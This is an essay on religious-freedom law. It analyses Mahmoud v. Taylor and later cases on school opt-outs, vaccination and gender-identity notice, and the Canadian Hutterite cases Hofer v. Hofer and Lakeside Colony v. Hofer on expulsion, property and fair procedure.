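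The injunction suggests that Alito's reasoning did not depend on the guidance. It covers any instructional use of the books, so the parents can withdraw a child even if the teacher only reads *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* aloud. It also applies equally to kindergarteners and fifth-graders, although Alito said that age matters. Sotomayor noticed both points, and they support her claim that reading a book can now be a burden by itself.

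Alito replied that Sotomayor's rule would let schools ridicule a pupil's religion as long as they did not make the pupil renounce it. She answered that ridicule can amount to coercion. If so, she also has to decide how much pressure is too much, and the two sides disagree partly about how much pressure a picture book puts on a six-year-old. Neither side cited any study of how such books affect children's beliefs.

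### Whether schools can manage the opt-outs

Sotomayor predicted chaos in schools. She noted that the country has more than 370 religious groups, whose members might object to stories about patriotism, eating meat, interfaith marriage or women with careers. Schools would have to guess which lessons might offend someone, warn the parents, supervise the children who left the classroom and write different tests for them. She expected some districts to drop books about gay and transgender people to avoid the trouble.

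The difficulty depends on how many families object and on how much their objections differ. Suppose a class reads 100 stories in a year. If ten families object to the same five, the teacher has to make arrangements five times. But if each of the ten families objects to a different ten stories, a child has to leave for every story.

Montgomery County was closer to the first situation, at least with these five books. Alito could reasonably say that a system that already handled opt-outs from sex education could also handle opt-outs from these books. He also noted that Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Arizona allow broad opt-outs without widespread problems. Sotomayor replied that only a handful of states let parents object to any material they choose, and that some of those require parents to agree with the school on an alternative lesson and pay for it. These states' experience is encouraging,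 but it doesn't show what would happen if many more parents opted out.

The board had a year of experience, but the opinions don't say how many pupils had left lessons. Alito thought the number should not matter, because if the board chose material that many families could not accept, it had caused the problem itself and could not use it as an excuse. This reasoning protects large religious groups as well as small ones. It also makes the families' right strongest when it is most disruptive, and the board can reduce the disruption only by changing how it teaches.

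Alito suggested that the board could put the books into a separate unit, as it did with sex education. Sotomayor objected that this would defeat the board's purpose, which was to include gay and transgender characters alongside other characters in ordinary reading lessons. She has a point about a separate unit, but the injunction doesn't require one. A teacher can read *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* during an ordinary English lesson if the parents know the date in advance and their children have somewhere else to go.

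She also thought local politics was working. Voters had removed three of the seven board members, the board had withdrawn two other books the parents disliked, and the parents had apparently never used the district's procedure for challenging materials. Alito replied that constitutional rights exist for people who cannot get what they want through politics.

### What is left of Mozert

Alito did not mention *Mozert*, though Sotomayor cited it as an example of the objections schools would now face. But his reasoning removes most of what Lively relied on. A court can't reject a claim just because the school only made pupils read, or because their parents could have chosen a church school, and it can't limit *Yoder* to the Amish. The lack of proof about how Tennessee teachers used the Holt readers would also matter less.

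It is harder to say whether the Tennessee parents would win. Bob Mozert objected, among other things, to stories that celebrate a woman's achievements outside the home. Such stories teach young children what to admire, much as *Prince & Knight* does. A judge who followed Alito's opinion closely would probably find that these stories burdened the parents' religion.

Stories that only described other religions are harder to judge. A judge might agree with Lively and call this part of the series neutral. But if Stolzenberg is right that even neutral teaching can weaken a child's faith, these stories still posed a real threat of undermining the parents' beliefs. Alito treated neutrality as one consideration among several and did not say which should prevail in such a case.

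If a judge found a burden, Hawkins County would struggle to justify its rule, since it had no evidence that its brief opt-outs did any harm. Kennedy's fear of requests from other families would carry little weight now, but her argument about critical reading is better. A Maryland pupil who misses *Prince & Knight* can learn the same reading skills from another book, whereas Kennedy doubted that any critical reading course would have suited the Tennessee parents. The county would have to prove that no such course would have suited them, and it would have little evidence about critical reading.

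Hull's order would therefore have a fair chance of surviving today, at least for the older pupils, who had a separate reading period. Teachers in the first four grades used the books all day, so parents who wanted their children to avoid them completely would be asking for much more than the Maryland parents did, and on Alito's reading of *Yoder* they would have to show more. Public schools still cannot tell children that other religions are wrong. Alito also wrote that opt-outs give parents no control over the curriculum.

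### The Amish and school vaccination

The first major attempt to extend *Mahmoud* beyond lessons came from Amish families in New York. The state let parents refuse school vaccinations on religious grounds until 2019, when legislators ended that exemption during the country's worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years but kept the medical one. The vaccination requirement also applies to private schools, and the state fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils.

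The schools and several Amish parents sued and lost in the lower courts. On 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and told it to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Remands Amish Parents' Challenge to Ending of Religious Exemptions* (2025). Such an order doesn't decide who should win, but Judge Paul Niemeyer, dissenting in a similar case from West Virginia, read this one as a binding instruction to apply *Mahmoud* to vaccine laws.

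The Second Circuit, in New York, ruled against the Amish again in *Miller v. McDonald* on 30 June 2026. The judges accepted that *Yoder* is a general principle and that the burden on the families might be serious. But they found that it differed in character from the burdens in *Yoder* and *Mahmoud*, because the vaccination law does not control what children learn or make them affirm a belief. The families argued that parents can correct a lesson at home but cannot reverse an injection. The judges replied that a heavier burden is not necessarily of the same kind.

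The distinction is reasonable, but the judges applied it to only part of the families' argument. The Amish also argued that learning in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development and that the fines would close their schools. The threat to the schools is closer to *Yoder* than the injection is, because it affects how the community raises its children.

New York might have won even under the compelling interest test. Its evidence was much better than Wisconsin's or Montgomery County's. City health officials had traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption, and nearly all the pupils in the Amish schools were unvaccinated. Measles and other preventable diseases had recently spread in some Amish communities. A state relying on such evidence would still have to explain why it exempts children for medical but not religious reasons. The judges thought this distinction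 was justified because the medical exemption protects children whom a particular vaccine would harm.

Other appeals courts have reached similar results. According to the Second Circuit, the Fourth Circuit removed an injunction that had created a religious exemption from West Virginia's vaccination law in *Perry v. Marteney* (2026). In *Kondilis v. City of Chicago* (2025), the Seventh Circuit decided that a rule on reporting COVID-19 vaccination status did not impose the kind of burden found in *Yoder*. The Ninth Circuit heard a challenge to California's school vaccination law in April 2026. It had not ruled by 7 July, when the California Attorney General notified it of the New York decision in a *Citation of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

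### Gender identity in California schools

Parents did better in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, a dispute over whether California schools could tell parents about a child's gender transition without the child's consent. In December 2025 a federal trial judge blocked the state policies that kept schools from doing so. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold, reasoning that *Mahmoud* did not control the case, according to *Supreme Court backs parents in school gender policy case* (2026).

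On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court restored the order for the parents who had sued. The justices again split six to three in an unsigned decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court hands California parents win over secret gender transition policy*. ReligiousLiberty.TV reports that the majority thought the policies probably violated both the Free Exercise Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of liberty. The Court was responding to an emergency request and did not make a final ruling on the policies. The ACLU of Southern California says the order covers only those parents while the appeal continues.

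The second ground could matter to parents who are not religious. In *Mahmoud*, Alito based the parents' right on free exercise alone. The law professor Joe Dunman argues that this leaves open important questions about where the right comes from, according to a summary of his paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor’s Unanswered Questions* (2026). A parent who disliked *Born Ready* for secular reasons could not use *Mahmoud*, but a similar parent in California might be able to rely on the general parental right from *Pierce*.

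The California decision has already helped another parent. In June 2026 a federal appeals court revived a New York mother's suit over a school that had hidden her daughter's gender transition from her, according to *Federal Appeals Court Revives Mother's Lawsuit Over School's Secret Sex Transition* (Coleman, 2026), a report on a conservative legal blog. The school district had conceded that the Supreme Court's decision partly undermined the ruling in its favour, but the mother still has to prove her case.

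The New York judges in *Miller* read the California decision as confirming that *Mahmoud* applies to more than lessons. They distinguished the California case because schools there were concealing something central to the child's upbringing, whereas the vaccination law involves no concealment. So far, parents have won where school staff took over part of the parents' role in shaping or guiding a child, and lost where the state set a health condition for attending school.

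### The child's own interest

None of the three opinions in *Mahmoud* weighs a child's interest separately from that of the child's own parents. Alito often wrote about children's religious development, but as something their parents have a right to direct. He quoted a pupil who had asked the board to let "students like me" opt out, but did not discuss whether she had a free exercise claim of her own.

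Sotomayor came somewhat closer, warning that missed lessons could harm children's learning and that gay and transgender pupils would suffer if schools removed books about people like them. But these arguments concerned children in general and other people's children. She did not discuss a pupil who disagrees with her parents and wants to stay for the lesson.

This omission is understandable for a five-year-old, who can hardly have a considered view. An 11-year-old might have one, but under the injunction only the parents' wishes count. The stakes are also lower than in *Yoder*, because a child who misses a few storybooks against her will loses much less than a teenager who misses high school.

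In *Miller*, the judges discussed the health of schoolchildren and the public but did not separately consider an Amish child's interest in being protected from measles.

The conflict is most direct in California. *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents* (Keaveney, 2026) describes it as one between parents' rights to instil their values and transgender children's rights to declare their own identities. California's policies let pupils decide whether their parents found out, which gave them a private say that an Amish girl testifying against her father would not have. The policies also kept parents, including those who would have been supportive, out of a major event in their child's life. If schools may now tell parents without the pupil's consent, pupils who fear their parents' reaction may not confide in a teacher either.

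## Hofer v. Hofer: leaving a Hutterite colony with nothing

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), several members of a Hutterite colony in Manitoba lost their homes, their work and any claim to the farm they had worked on because they had joined another church. They had more to lose than the parents in the American school cases, who risked a small fine or the loss of free schooling. The former members sued for a share of the colony's assets and lost in three courts, the last of them the Supreme Court of Canada. The Supreme Court has since required fair procedure before a colony expels anyone, but its 1970 ruling on property still stands.

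### The converts at Interlake Colony

Hofer is a common Hutterite surname, shared by people on both sides of the case. The plaintiffs belonged to Interlake Colony and had become followers of the Radio Church of God, which the American broadcaster Herbert W. Armstrong had founded in the 1930s. Armstrong expected his followers to rest on Saturdays, avoid pork and give a tenth of their income to his church. These rules fitted badly with life on a communal farm, where members had no income to give, and the colony expelled the plaintiffs.

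They went to court to contest the expulsion and claim a share of the property. Brian Dickson, the trial judge in Manitoba and later chief justice of Canada, ruled against them, and so did the Manitoba Court of Appeal. The Supreme Court of Canada also ruled against them, with only Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissenting.

The case depended largely on whether a colony was a partnership or held its property for a religious purpose. In a partnership, the members owned the farm together, and a court could dissolve the business and pay each of them a share. But if the colony held its property for a religious purpose, members did not own it and could use it only while they belonged, so a person who stopped being a Hutterite would have no claim to it.

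### What members agreed to

The colonies adopted a common constitution in 1950, and Justice Urie set out its property rules in the Federal Court's *Wipf v. The Queen* (1973), a dispute over Hutterites' income tax. Only members of the Hutterian Brethren Church could belong to a colony, and the colony's men voted on whether to admit them. Whatever people owned when they joined passed to the colony, as did anything they inherited later. Members promised the colony all their time, labour and earnings without pay. Under article 39, anyone who left or was expelled could take none of the colony's property, even what they had brought in, and heirs and creditors had no claim to it either.

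Individual colonies put nearly the same terms into their own founding documents. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Federal Court of Appeal reproduced the founding document of Mixburn Colony in Alberta. In return, the colony had to support a member's family and educate the children, even after the member died, but only while the family obeyed its rules. The colony could dissolve only if three-quarters of its members agreed.

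Mixburn's terms also required members' husbands, wives and children to give the colony all their labour without pay while they lived there, even if they were not members and had never signed the terms. A boy who started farm work at 15 and joined the church at 22 would have worked for seven years before he agreed to the terms. The argument that Hutterites consent to working without pay does not cover those years, though the colony keeps their value too.

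According to evidence in the 1973 tax case, Hutterites had no savings, insurance, houses, vehicles or tools of their own, and drew no government pensions or children's allowances. The law professor Alvin Esau, in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, points out that the losers in most disputes over church property still have their own homes. A Hutterite who loses has only the skills learned on the colony and perhaps a parting gift.

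### An arm of the church

Justice Roland Ritchie, writing for the majority, thought Interlake was "merely an arm of the church". The colony was prosperous, but no member had a right to any of the profits, and the farm existed so that the Brethren could live as they believed Christians should. He therefore could not treat the colony as a partnership. Only members of the Hutterite church could belong to the colony, so those who joined the Radio Church of God had given up their place in both. Under the articles, they had no claim to the property.

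Chief Justice John Cartwright relied on contract. The plaintiffs had agreed to the articles, and he saw no breach of religious freedom in a person agreeing to give up certain property if he left a church.

Ritchie's reasoning depends on how a judge sees a colony's purpose, and in 1939 the same court had described a colony rather differently. It had to decide whether Barickman Colony, also in Manitoba, counted as a farmer under a law on farmers' debts. Chief Justice Lyman Duff held that it did, because its members lived by farming and the corporation was simply their legal means of managing their affairs. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, since a colony can be both a church and a farm. But Ritchie could have given more weight to the farm, which would have made the plaintiffs' partnership argument look stronger.

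The number of converts also hardly matters under his approach. Esau explains that when a Canadian church splits, judges look for the terms on which it holds its property and award everything to the side that still meets them. In an Ontario case from 1867, the judge suggested that even one loyal member could retain the church against all the others, including the man who had given the land. By that logic, if 50 of a colony's 60 members converted, the other 10 might keep the whole farm.

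Cartwright's ground is easier to apply, because a judge only has to read what the members agreed to. It also fits a later Supreme Court of Canada ruling about people expelled from an Ethiopian Orthodox congregation in Toronto. The court held that joining a church creates a contract only if those involved intended to take on legal obligations. According to The Canadian Press (2021), Justice Malcolm Rowe thought this intention was more likely where property or employment is at stake, and a Hutterite's promise concerns both. A judge also could not easily have called communal ownership contrary to public policy, because a statute published by the Government of Manitoba incorporated Barickman Colony for people who wanted to enjoy "all things in common".

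Still, courts refuse to enforce some promises however clearly people make them, such as a contract to work for one employer for life with no right to quit. Cartwright had to show that the Hutterites' promise was different, and he argued that members remained free to leave.

*Hofer* also helped Hutterites who stayed. The tax authorities had assessed members of some Alberta colonies on equal shares of their colony's profits, and Urie agreed in 1973, reasoning that the members had earned the money before handing it over. The Federal Court of Appeal applied *Hofer* and reversed him, holding that members were never entitled to the profits and that their only taxable income was the value of their keep. The result is at least consistent with *Hofer*, since the government could not tax members on a share that the courts would deny them if they left.

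### Pigeon's dissent and Kymlicka's reading

Pigeon thought that freedom of religion had to include the freedom to give up a religion. A church could make rules for its members, but not rules that in practice took this freedom away. People born on a colony grow up among believers and own nothing, and if they lose their faith they also lose their home and livelihood. Pigeon thought this made it almost impossible for them to leave.

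Cartwright could reply that the articles hadn't stopped anyone at Interlake from changing religion, since the plaintiffs had done so. "Almost impossible" is also too strong, because some Hutterites leave with nothing. But many of them are young and single, and a man of 45 with a wife and six children is in a much worse position. The underlying disagreement between Pigeon and Cartwright was about whether a right to leave can be so hard to use that a court should treat it as missing.

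The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka uses the case in *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance* (1996) to contrast two kinds of religious toleration. In one, the state protects each person's freedom to question and abandon a faith, while in the other it protects each religious group's power to govern itself, including its power over dissenters. His main example of group self-government is the Ottoman Empire, where Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish communities ran their own courts and schools for about five centuries. The faiths lived together fairly peacefully, but leaving Islam was a crime for Muslims, and Christian and Jewish leaders also restricted dissent. Kymlicka reads the majority in *Hofer* as protecting the group's freedom to live by its doctrine, and thinks Pigeon's view is the properly liberal one.

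Like Arneson and Shapiro, Kymlicka thinks people need to be able to examine their way of life and change it. A Hutterite who rejects his faith after examining it but cannot afford to leave has lost much of what makes the examination worthwhile. Kymlicka directs this argument at the American philosopher John Rawls, whose later work defended individual rights as the way for people of different faiths to live together. But people of different faiths lived together under the Ottomans without individual rights. A liberal who wants to help the Interlake converts therefore has to explain why being able to change one's mind matters, and many religious people will reject the explanation.

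The Ottoman comparison overstates the colony's power. Hutterite elders could not have anyone jailed for apostasy, and Cartwright's reasoning gave religious groups no special privilege, since a commune of atheists could have written the same articles. But Kymlicka has a point about the courts, because a pacifist colony could hardly stop a former member from taking a share of the cattle without the backing of property law.

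Kymlicka thinks Pigeon was right, but that does not commit him to having the state overrule every religious community that disagrees. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) he gives some weight to exemptions that governments granted long ago to groups such as the Amish and the Mennonites, even if liberals now regret them.

### Which losses a court can repair

Leaving a religion always involves some loss, and Pigeon's argument needs a way to tell which losses the law should address. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British political theorist Brian Barry distinguished three kinds of cost. Some are intrinsic. A person who leaves the Catholic Church can no longer receive its sacraments, and no legislature could change that. Associative costs arise when friends and relatives shun the person who left. This can be very painful, but people in a free country may choose their company. External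 costs are losses that others have no right to impose, as when an employer dismisses a worker for leaving the employer's church. Barry thought the state should act against external costs.

A convert at Interlake lost his place in Hutterite worship, which he presumably no longer wanted, and perhaps the company of relatives, which no judge could restore. His home, his living and his years of unpaid work are harder to classify. A colony is its members' employer, landlord and pension fund as well as their church, and an ordinary pension fund could not keep a worker's contributions because he had changed his religion. That comparison seems a good reason to treat at least part of the loss as external, even though the colony's defenders can say that he never owned any of the property, so the colony took nothing from him. It doesn't determine how much a court should order the colony to pay.

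Suppose a colony has 60 adult members, is worth $6 million after debts and makes $300,000 a year after paying for everyone's keep. A member leaves at 45 after working there for 25 years. He could have earned $30,000 a year elsewhere, and the colony spent $24,000 a year on his keep. By this measure, he gave the colony $6,000 a year more than he received, or $150,000 in total without interest. The table compares three rules, assuming anyone else who leaves has worked just as long.

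| Rule | Each person who leaves receives | Colony's wealth after one departure | Colony's wealth after ten departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No share | $0 | $6 million (about $101,700 per remaining member) | $6 million ($120,000 per remaining member) |
| Equal share | $100,000 | $5.9 million ($100,000 per remaining member) | $5 million ($100,000 per remaining member) |
| Payment for past labour | $150,000 | $5.85 million (about $99,200 per remaining member) | $4.5 million ($90,000 per remaining member) |

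Under the rule in *Hofer*, an expelled member gets no share of the colony's property, so he cannot pay his first month's rent. The members who stay become slightly richer on paper, but none of them can take the money out. The colony loses only a worker when it expels someone.

An equal share would let him rent a house and train for a trade. The remaining members would be no poorer per head, but their wealth is in land, barns and machinery, so the colony would have to raise the cash. It could pay one person out of four months' profit. Paying ten would take more than three years' profit, and selling land to raise the money would reduce the colony's future income.

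Payment for past labour would require accounts that a colony has no other reason to keep, though it may seem fairest because it reflects what the person put in. Small changes in those accounts would also make a large difference to the payment. If his keep had cost $29,000 a year, he would receive only $25,000. If the accounts also included the cost of feeding and schooling his four children, he might owe the colony money. If all 60 members had claims of $150,000, the total would be $9 million, half as much again as the colony is worth, and the first 40 to leave would take everything.

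### Whether payouts would end common ownership

That last possibility is a serious objection to generous payouts. A member with doubts would have a reason to leave before the others did, much as depositors rush to withdraw money from a bank they think is failing. Even with equal shares, each member would know how much they could collect by leaving. The offer would tempt a 30-year-old mechanic more than an 80-year-old widow, so the colony might lose the people whose work supports everyone else.

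The members who stay have religious freedom too, and the person leaving did not create all of the colony's wealth. A new colony starts with money and equipment from its parent colony, and earlier members also worked without pay.

But Hutterites do divide property when the people moving out remain Hutterites, as when they found a new colony. After 1992, a quarrel over a senior elder's leadership split Manitoba's roughly 100 colonies into two camps of nearly equal size, and some colonies split internally. According to Esau, the leaders eventually agreed to stop most of the lawsuits by dividing assets at the disputed colonies in proportion to each group's numbers. Colonies in both camps continued to hold their property in common. These divisions had advantages that a payout to an individual would lack, because leaders could negotiate the terms and each group could keep farming together with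 what it received. Still, the settlement makes it hard to argue that any division of property would destroy community of goods.

A smaller, fixed payment would therefore be more workable than an equal share or back pay. The colony in the example might give each departing member $25,000 for rent, tools and training. Ten departures would cost $250,000, which is less than a year's profit, and few people would abandon a secure home and their families for that amount. The money would not repay 25 years of work, but it would address the part of Pigeon's complaint that money can fix most easily. A judge would struggle to order it because neither the articles nor partnership law provides a basis for such a figure. A legislature could set the amount, or colonies could adopt such payments themselves.

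### Communes and monks in American courts

American courts had enforced similar agreements since the nineteenth century. In *Goesele v. Bimeler* (1852), heirs of Johannes Goesele claimed his part of Zoar, a communal settlement of German Separatists in Ohio. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had given up individual ownership when he agreed to the community's articles, so his heirs had nothing to inherit. In *Baker v. Nachtrieb* (1856), the Court also ruled against Joshua Nachtrieb, who had left the Harmony Society in Pennsylvania. He had accepted a $200 donation when he left and signed a paper saying he had withdrawn, and the Court held that the paper bound him.

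A case about a monk's estate involved an issue closer to the one Cartwright and Pigeon disagreed about. Augustin Wirth, a Benedictine, had earned royalties from religious books, and after his death his order claimed the money because he had promised to own nothing. A federal appeals court thought the promise was against public policy. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Order of St. Benedict v. Steinhauser* (1914) and enforced the promise, reasoning that Wirth had been legally free to leave the order at any time.

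So the American justices, like Cartwright, thought a legal right to leave was enough, even for someone who would have left with nothing. That view is easier to accept when the member is a monk, who usually grows up outside his order, chooses it as an adult, and has no wife or children whose home depends on his staying. The Interlake plaintiffs, by contrast, had grown up in the community whose church they joined.

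More recently, some American judges have declined to decide such disputes. In two South Dakota cases from the 1990s, courts refused to rule on whether a minority faction had rights in a colony's property. Esau explains that a ruling would have required them to settle a religious quarrel between Hutterites, which the First Amendment forbids. The state's supreme court later ordered the dismissal of a suit to dissolve the corporation that owned Hutterville Colony. The colony's factions kept fighting, and Justice Konenkamp wrote the opinion in their third appeal.

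A court that refuses to decide such a dispute avoids ruling on theology, but it favours whoever already controls the land and the bank account. In a dispute like the one at Interlake, that would usually be the members who stayed.

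## Lakeside Colony v. Hofer: fair procedure before expulsion

The leaders of Lakeside Colony, near Winnipeg, expelled Daniel Hofer Sr. after a quarrel over a hog feeder, but he refused to leave. Although they controlled the land, they needed a court's help to remove him and six supporters. The colony sued, and two Manitoba courts ruled in its favour. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada reversed those rulings by six votes to one because the colony had not observed natural justice, the common-law requirement of notice, a chance to answer and an unbiased decision-maker. The justices did not question the colony's right to expel people or its ownership of everything on the farm.

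### A quarrel over a hog feeder

Hofer said he had invented the feeder. Crystal Spring, a nearby colony, had patented a similar one, and Hofer accused its leaders of stealing his design to make up for farm losses, according to Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990). When the patent's new owner began to enforce it, Lakeside told Hofer to stop making his version, but he refused.

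Even if Hofer was right about the invention, his position inside the colony was weak. Members promised the colony all their labour and earnings, so any profit from the feeder belonged to Lakeside, and its leaders could reasonably claim the right to decide whether to fight over the patent.

Hutterites usually deal with disobedience in stages. Someone speaks to the offender privately, then comes back with a few others, and finally the whole colony meets and chooses a punishment. The offender may have to eat and worship alone for a time, and in the worst cases nobody will speak to him. Hutterites describe the punishment as an offer that lets the offender reconcile with the colony. In their view, someone who refuses it has excommunicated himself.

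According to the summary printed with the Supreme Court of Canada's *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992), the colony's voting members, all baptised men, met to discuss Hofer's refusal. When he kept talking, the chairman asked him to leave and suggested that the others shun him at meals and worship. Hofer would not accept this. After more discussion, he was told that he was "expelling himself" and no longer belonged to the church. The members took no formal vote. Ten days later they met again to see whether he would repent and ask to come back, but he stayed away.

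Hofer had asked for a "higher court" of the church to consider the matter, and its ministers reluctantly agreed. But the colony's lawyers then wrote to him and two others, telling them to leave the land by a date before that hearing. When they stayed, the colony sued.

Three of the other defendants were Hofer's adult sons, who were also members. The colony thought they had lost their membership automatically by supporting their father, so it held no meeting about them. The remaining three were young men who had not yet joined the church. Their parents were still members and took no part in the case. The colony told the young men to leave after a meeting. They did not know the meeting would consider their removal, and nobody had warned them that they might lose their homes.

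Hutterites have traditionally avoided secular courts. In *Hofer v. Hofer* and a 1921 Alberta case, people who had broken with a colony sued it. At Lakeside, the colony itself sued people who still claimed to be members. Its leaders were pacifists and could hardly remove seven men from the farm by force, but a court order would allow the state to do so.

### Why a court could decide who belonged

Justice Charles Gonthier, who wrote for the majority, began by accepting that judges are slow to decide who belongs to a voluntary association, especially a religious one, but will do so if property or another legal right depends on the answer. Lakeside relied on its right as a landowner to keep strangers off the farm. Hofer and his sons, if they were still members, had a contractual right under the colony's articles to live there and receive its support. Gonthier thought it mattered little whether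 this was called a property right or a contractual one. He called the rights "of the utmost importance", and Hofer and his sons asked only that the court not help remove them from the colony.

As in the South Dakota disputes, declining to decide would not have been neutral, because it would have left Hofer in his house.

Gonthier applied a three-part test from *Baird v. Wells* (1890), a case about a member whom an English social club, the Pelican Club, had asked to resign for ungentlemanly behaviour (Oza, *Voluntary Associations and the Rule of Law*). Under this test, a judge decides whether the association followed its own rules, observed natural justice and acted in good faith, not whether the member deserved to be expelled. Who invented the feeder was therefore no longer at issue. Lakeside accepted that it had to meet this standard.

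The colony won most of the argument about its rules. Hofer's side argued that a 1951 Act of Parliament incorporating the church had left all discipline to its nine managers. Gonthier found it absurd to expect nine people to supervise discipline in hundreds of colonies, and he treated the corporation as legally distinct from the church. Hofer's side also argued that the written constitution gave the power to make final decisions to a larger board, so the senior elder, who led Lakeside's branch of the church, could not leave one to a few ministers he chose. Gonthier replied that a well-established custom can be an unwritten term of the members' agreement.

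Gonthier knew the risks of interpreting a religious group's customs. He quoted the law professor Zechariah Chafee, who had warned in 1930 that such cases often amount to "an appeal from a learned body to an unlearned body". Gonthier thought this was a reason for courts to be slow to take a case, but that once a court had taken one, it had to understand the customs as well as it could.

### Why Hofer had not expelled himself

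Lakeside's best argument was that Hofer had expelled himself from the church by refusing his punishment, so the colony had made no decision that required a vote or notice.

The documents gave this some support. Under the church's constitution, a colony could expel a member upon a majority vote "or upon" certain conduct, such as disobedience, which implied that some conduct might justify expulsion without a vote. Lakeside's own articles more clearly required a majority vote for one of the listed causes.

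Gonthier answered that even if a member expels himself, somebody has to decide whether he has done so. The constitution did not explain how, so the articles' requirement of a vote applied. Because Hutterites tend to reach decisions without a show of hands, he accepted that a clear enough consensus would also count. He added that a person can resign through conduct, but only if that conduct shows an intention to leave, and Hofer's showed that he intended to stay.

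This answer is convincing, and it doesn't interfere with Hutterite belief. The colony can still teach that an unrepentant sinner cuts himself off from the church. The court only had to determine who had decided to end a man's legal right to his home, and it was plainly the men at the meeting who had made that decision.

The colony therefore owed Hofer a fair procedure, which Gonthier required "no matter how obvious the decision to be made may be". It had to tell him why it might expel him; telling him only that a meeting would discuss his conduct was not enough. It also had to let him reply, though it had some freedom over how. Gonthier found the notice to Hofer defective. The second meeting did not correct the first because the men had come only to see whether he would ask for readmission, not to reconsider their decision. Later meetings came after the colony had sued. The sons and the three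 younger men had received no notice.

He did not rule on bias, which Hofer's side had also raised. The issue would have been difficult because the voters in a colony are the accused man's relatives and workmates, and everyone knows about the quarrel. Oza notes that impartiality cannot mean the same thing in an association as in a courtroom, because the people deciding usually know the facts and often have some indirect interest in the result. Hofer had a more specific reason to worry, because the senior elder, Jacob Kleinsasser, was also the minister at Crystal Spring, the colony Hofer had accused of theft. By custom, the senior elder chose the ministers who would hear an appeal.

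### McLachlin's dissent

Justice Beverley McLachlin thought the majority had overlooked the purpose of notice, which is to let people prepare and present a defence. She believed that Hofer's group had known what was at stake and had been able to make their case. She also accepted the colony's account that the defendants had freely chosen expulsion, knowing the consequences, so the colony did not need to give notice of a decision that was not its own.

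Her argument is strongest in Hofer's own case. He attended the meeting, argued his side, heard the punishment and refused it. A letter in advance might have changed nothing, and he could have stayed by accepting the punishment.

The argument that they resigned is much weaker for the three sons. The colony took their support for their father as a sign that they had left, and it is hard to see how they freely chose a penalty that nobody had mentioned to them. More generally, if refusing to submit counts as resigning, an association could say that anyone who criticises its leaders has chosen to leave, and no critic would be entitled to a hearing.

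### Wall and Aga: no legal right, no review

Hofer could challenge his expulsion in court because his home and livelihood depended on his membership in the colony. The Supreme Court of Canada has since made clear that people who lose only their place in a congregation usually cannot bring such a challenge.

A committee of elders expelled Randy Wall, a Calgary estate agent, from his congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses because they thought he was not sufficiently repentant for his drunkenness. Other Witnesses then shunned him, and many of his clients had been Witnesses. Two Alberta courts agreed to consider his complaint that the procedure was unfair. In *Highwood Congregation v. Wall* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that they should not have agreed to consider it.

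The court gave three reasons. First, Wall had applied for judicial review, the procedure by which courts supervise state power, but a congregation's power comes from its members' agreement. Second, he had no legal right for the court to protect, since unfairness alone was not enough and he had no right to business from fellow believers. Third, courts have "neither legitimacy nor institutional capacity" to settle contentious religious questions, as the summary in *JW WALL RULING* (2018) puts it, and even a group's procedural rules may raise such questions.

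The last reason is hard to reconcile with *Lakeside*. Gonthier relied on evidence about Hutterite custom and declined to give legal effect to the colony's belief about what refusing a punishment means. That belief seems at least as doctrinal as a Witness elder's view of repentance. The justices in *Wall* distinguished *Lakeside*, and the obvious difference is that Hofer's right to his home depended on whether he was still a member. That explains why a court had to answer the question even though it was religious.

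*Ethiopian Orthodox Tewahedo Church v. Aga* (2021) concerned five people expelled from a Toronto congregation. They had served on a committee investigating an alleged heresy and objected when the archbishop did not act on its findings. Ontario's appeal court thought they might have a contract with the church, partly because they had applied for membership and made regular payments. The Supreme Court disagreed, again unanimously, because even a written constitution is not a contract unless the members intended it to be legally binding. Oza compares this to a book club, which can have rules that nobody could enforce in court.

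A Hutterite therefore has better access to the courts than most other believers, because the same articles that deny him any share of the assets if he leaves also promise him a home until the colony validly expels him. Wall, who had kept his own property, had no such promise. This limit on court review is sensible, since judges would otherwise have to supervise quarrels within congregations. But it depends on the form of a person's relationship with the group, not on how much the expulsion hurts. Being shunned by one's family may be worse than losing a job, and no contract covers it. Whether the state can respond to shunning in some other way became an issue in Norway.

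The rule also gives religious groups a reason to say that their constitutions are not legally binding. A church that rents a hall would lose little by saying this, but a colony relies on its articles being binding to keep its property together.

### Why an association owes its members fairness

It is not obvious why Lakeside owed Hofer a hearing, because the colony's power came from property and contract. A homeowner can tell a guest to leave without explaining why, and Oza points out that ordinary contract law does not require an employer to hear from a worker before dismissing him.

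One explanation is that large associations govern people much as a state does. The English judge Lord Denning thought a trade union's rules were a legislative code, which courts should control as they control other lawmaking. Oza objects that a state must also be neutral between religions and answer to its citizens in elections. If Lakeside had to meet the same conditions, it could not prefer Hutterite beliefs to any others and would no longer be a Hutterite colony. He also argues that people can leave an association in a way that most cannot leave a state.

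Another explanation is that members implicitly agree to fair treatment when they join, so judges can read that promise into the contract. Oza finds this plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why judges read the promise into the rules of clubs and unions but not into most other contracts.

Oza's own answer draws on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who wrote that groups are held together by commitment to a common purpose and by general rules within which members pursue their own purposes. Rules can guide members only if they can rely on the leaders to apply them as announced. If the leaders decide cases by whim, members will watch the leaders and ignore the rules. Oza concludes that a group that governs by rules has to apply them fairly, and that a group owes its members less procedure the more it depends on shared commitment.

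This works well for a union, whose members may have little in common besides their trade, but it explains the dissent in Lakeside better than the result. Hutterites share a faith, a farm and nearly all their meals, so on Oza's account their colony should owe its members less procedure than most associations do. He notes that McLachlin's dissent reflects this concern, but six of the seven judges required full notice.

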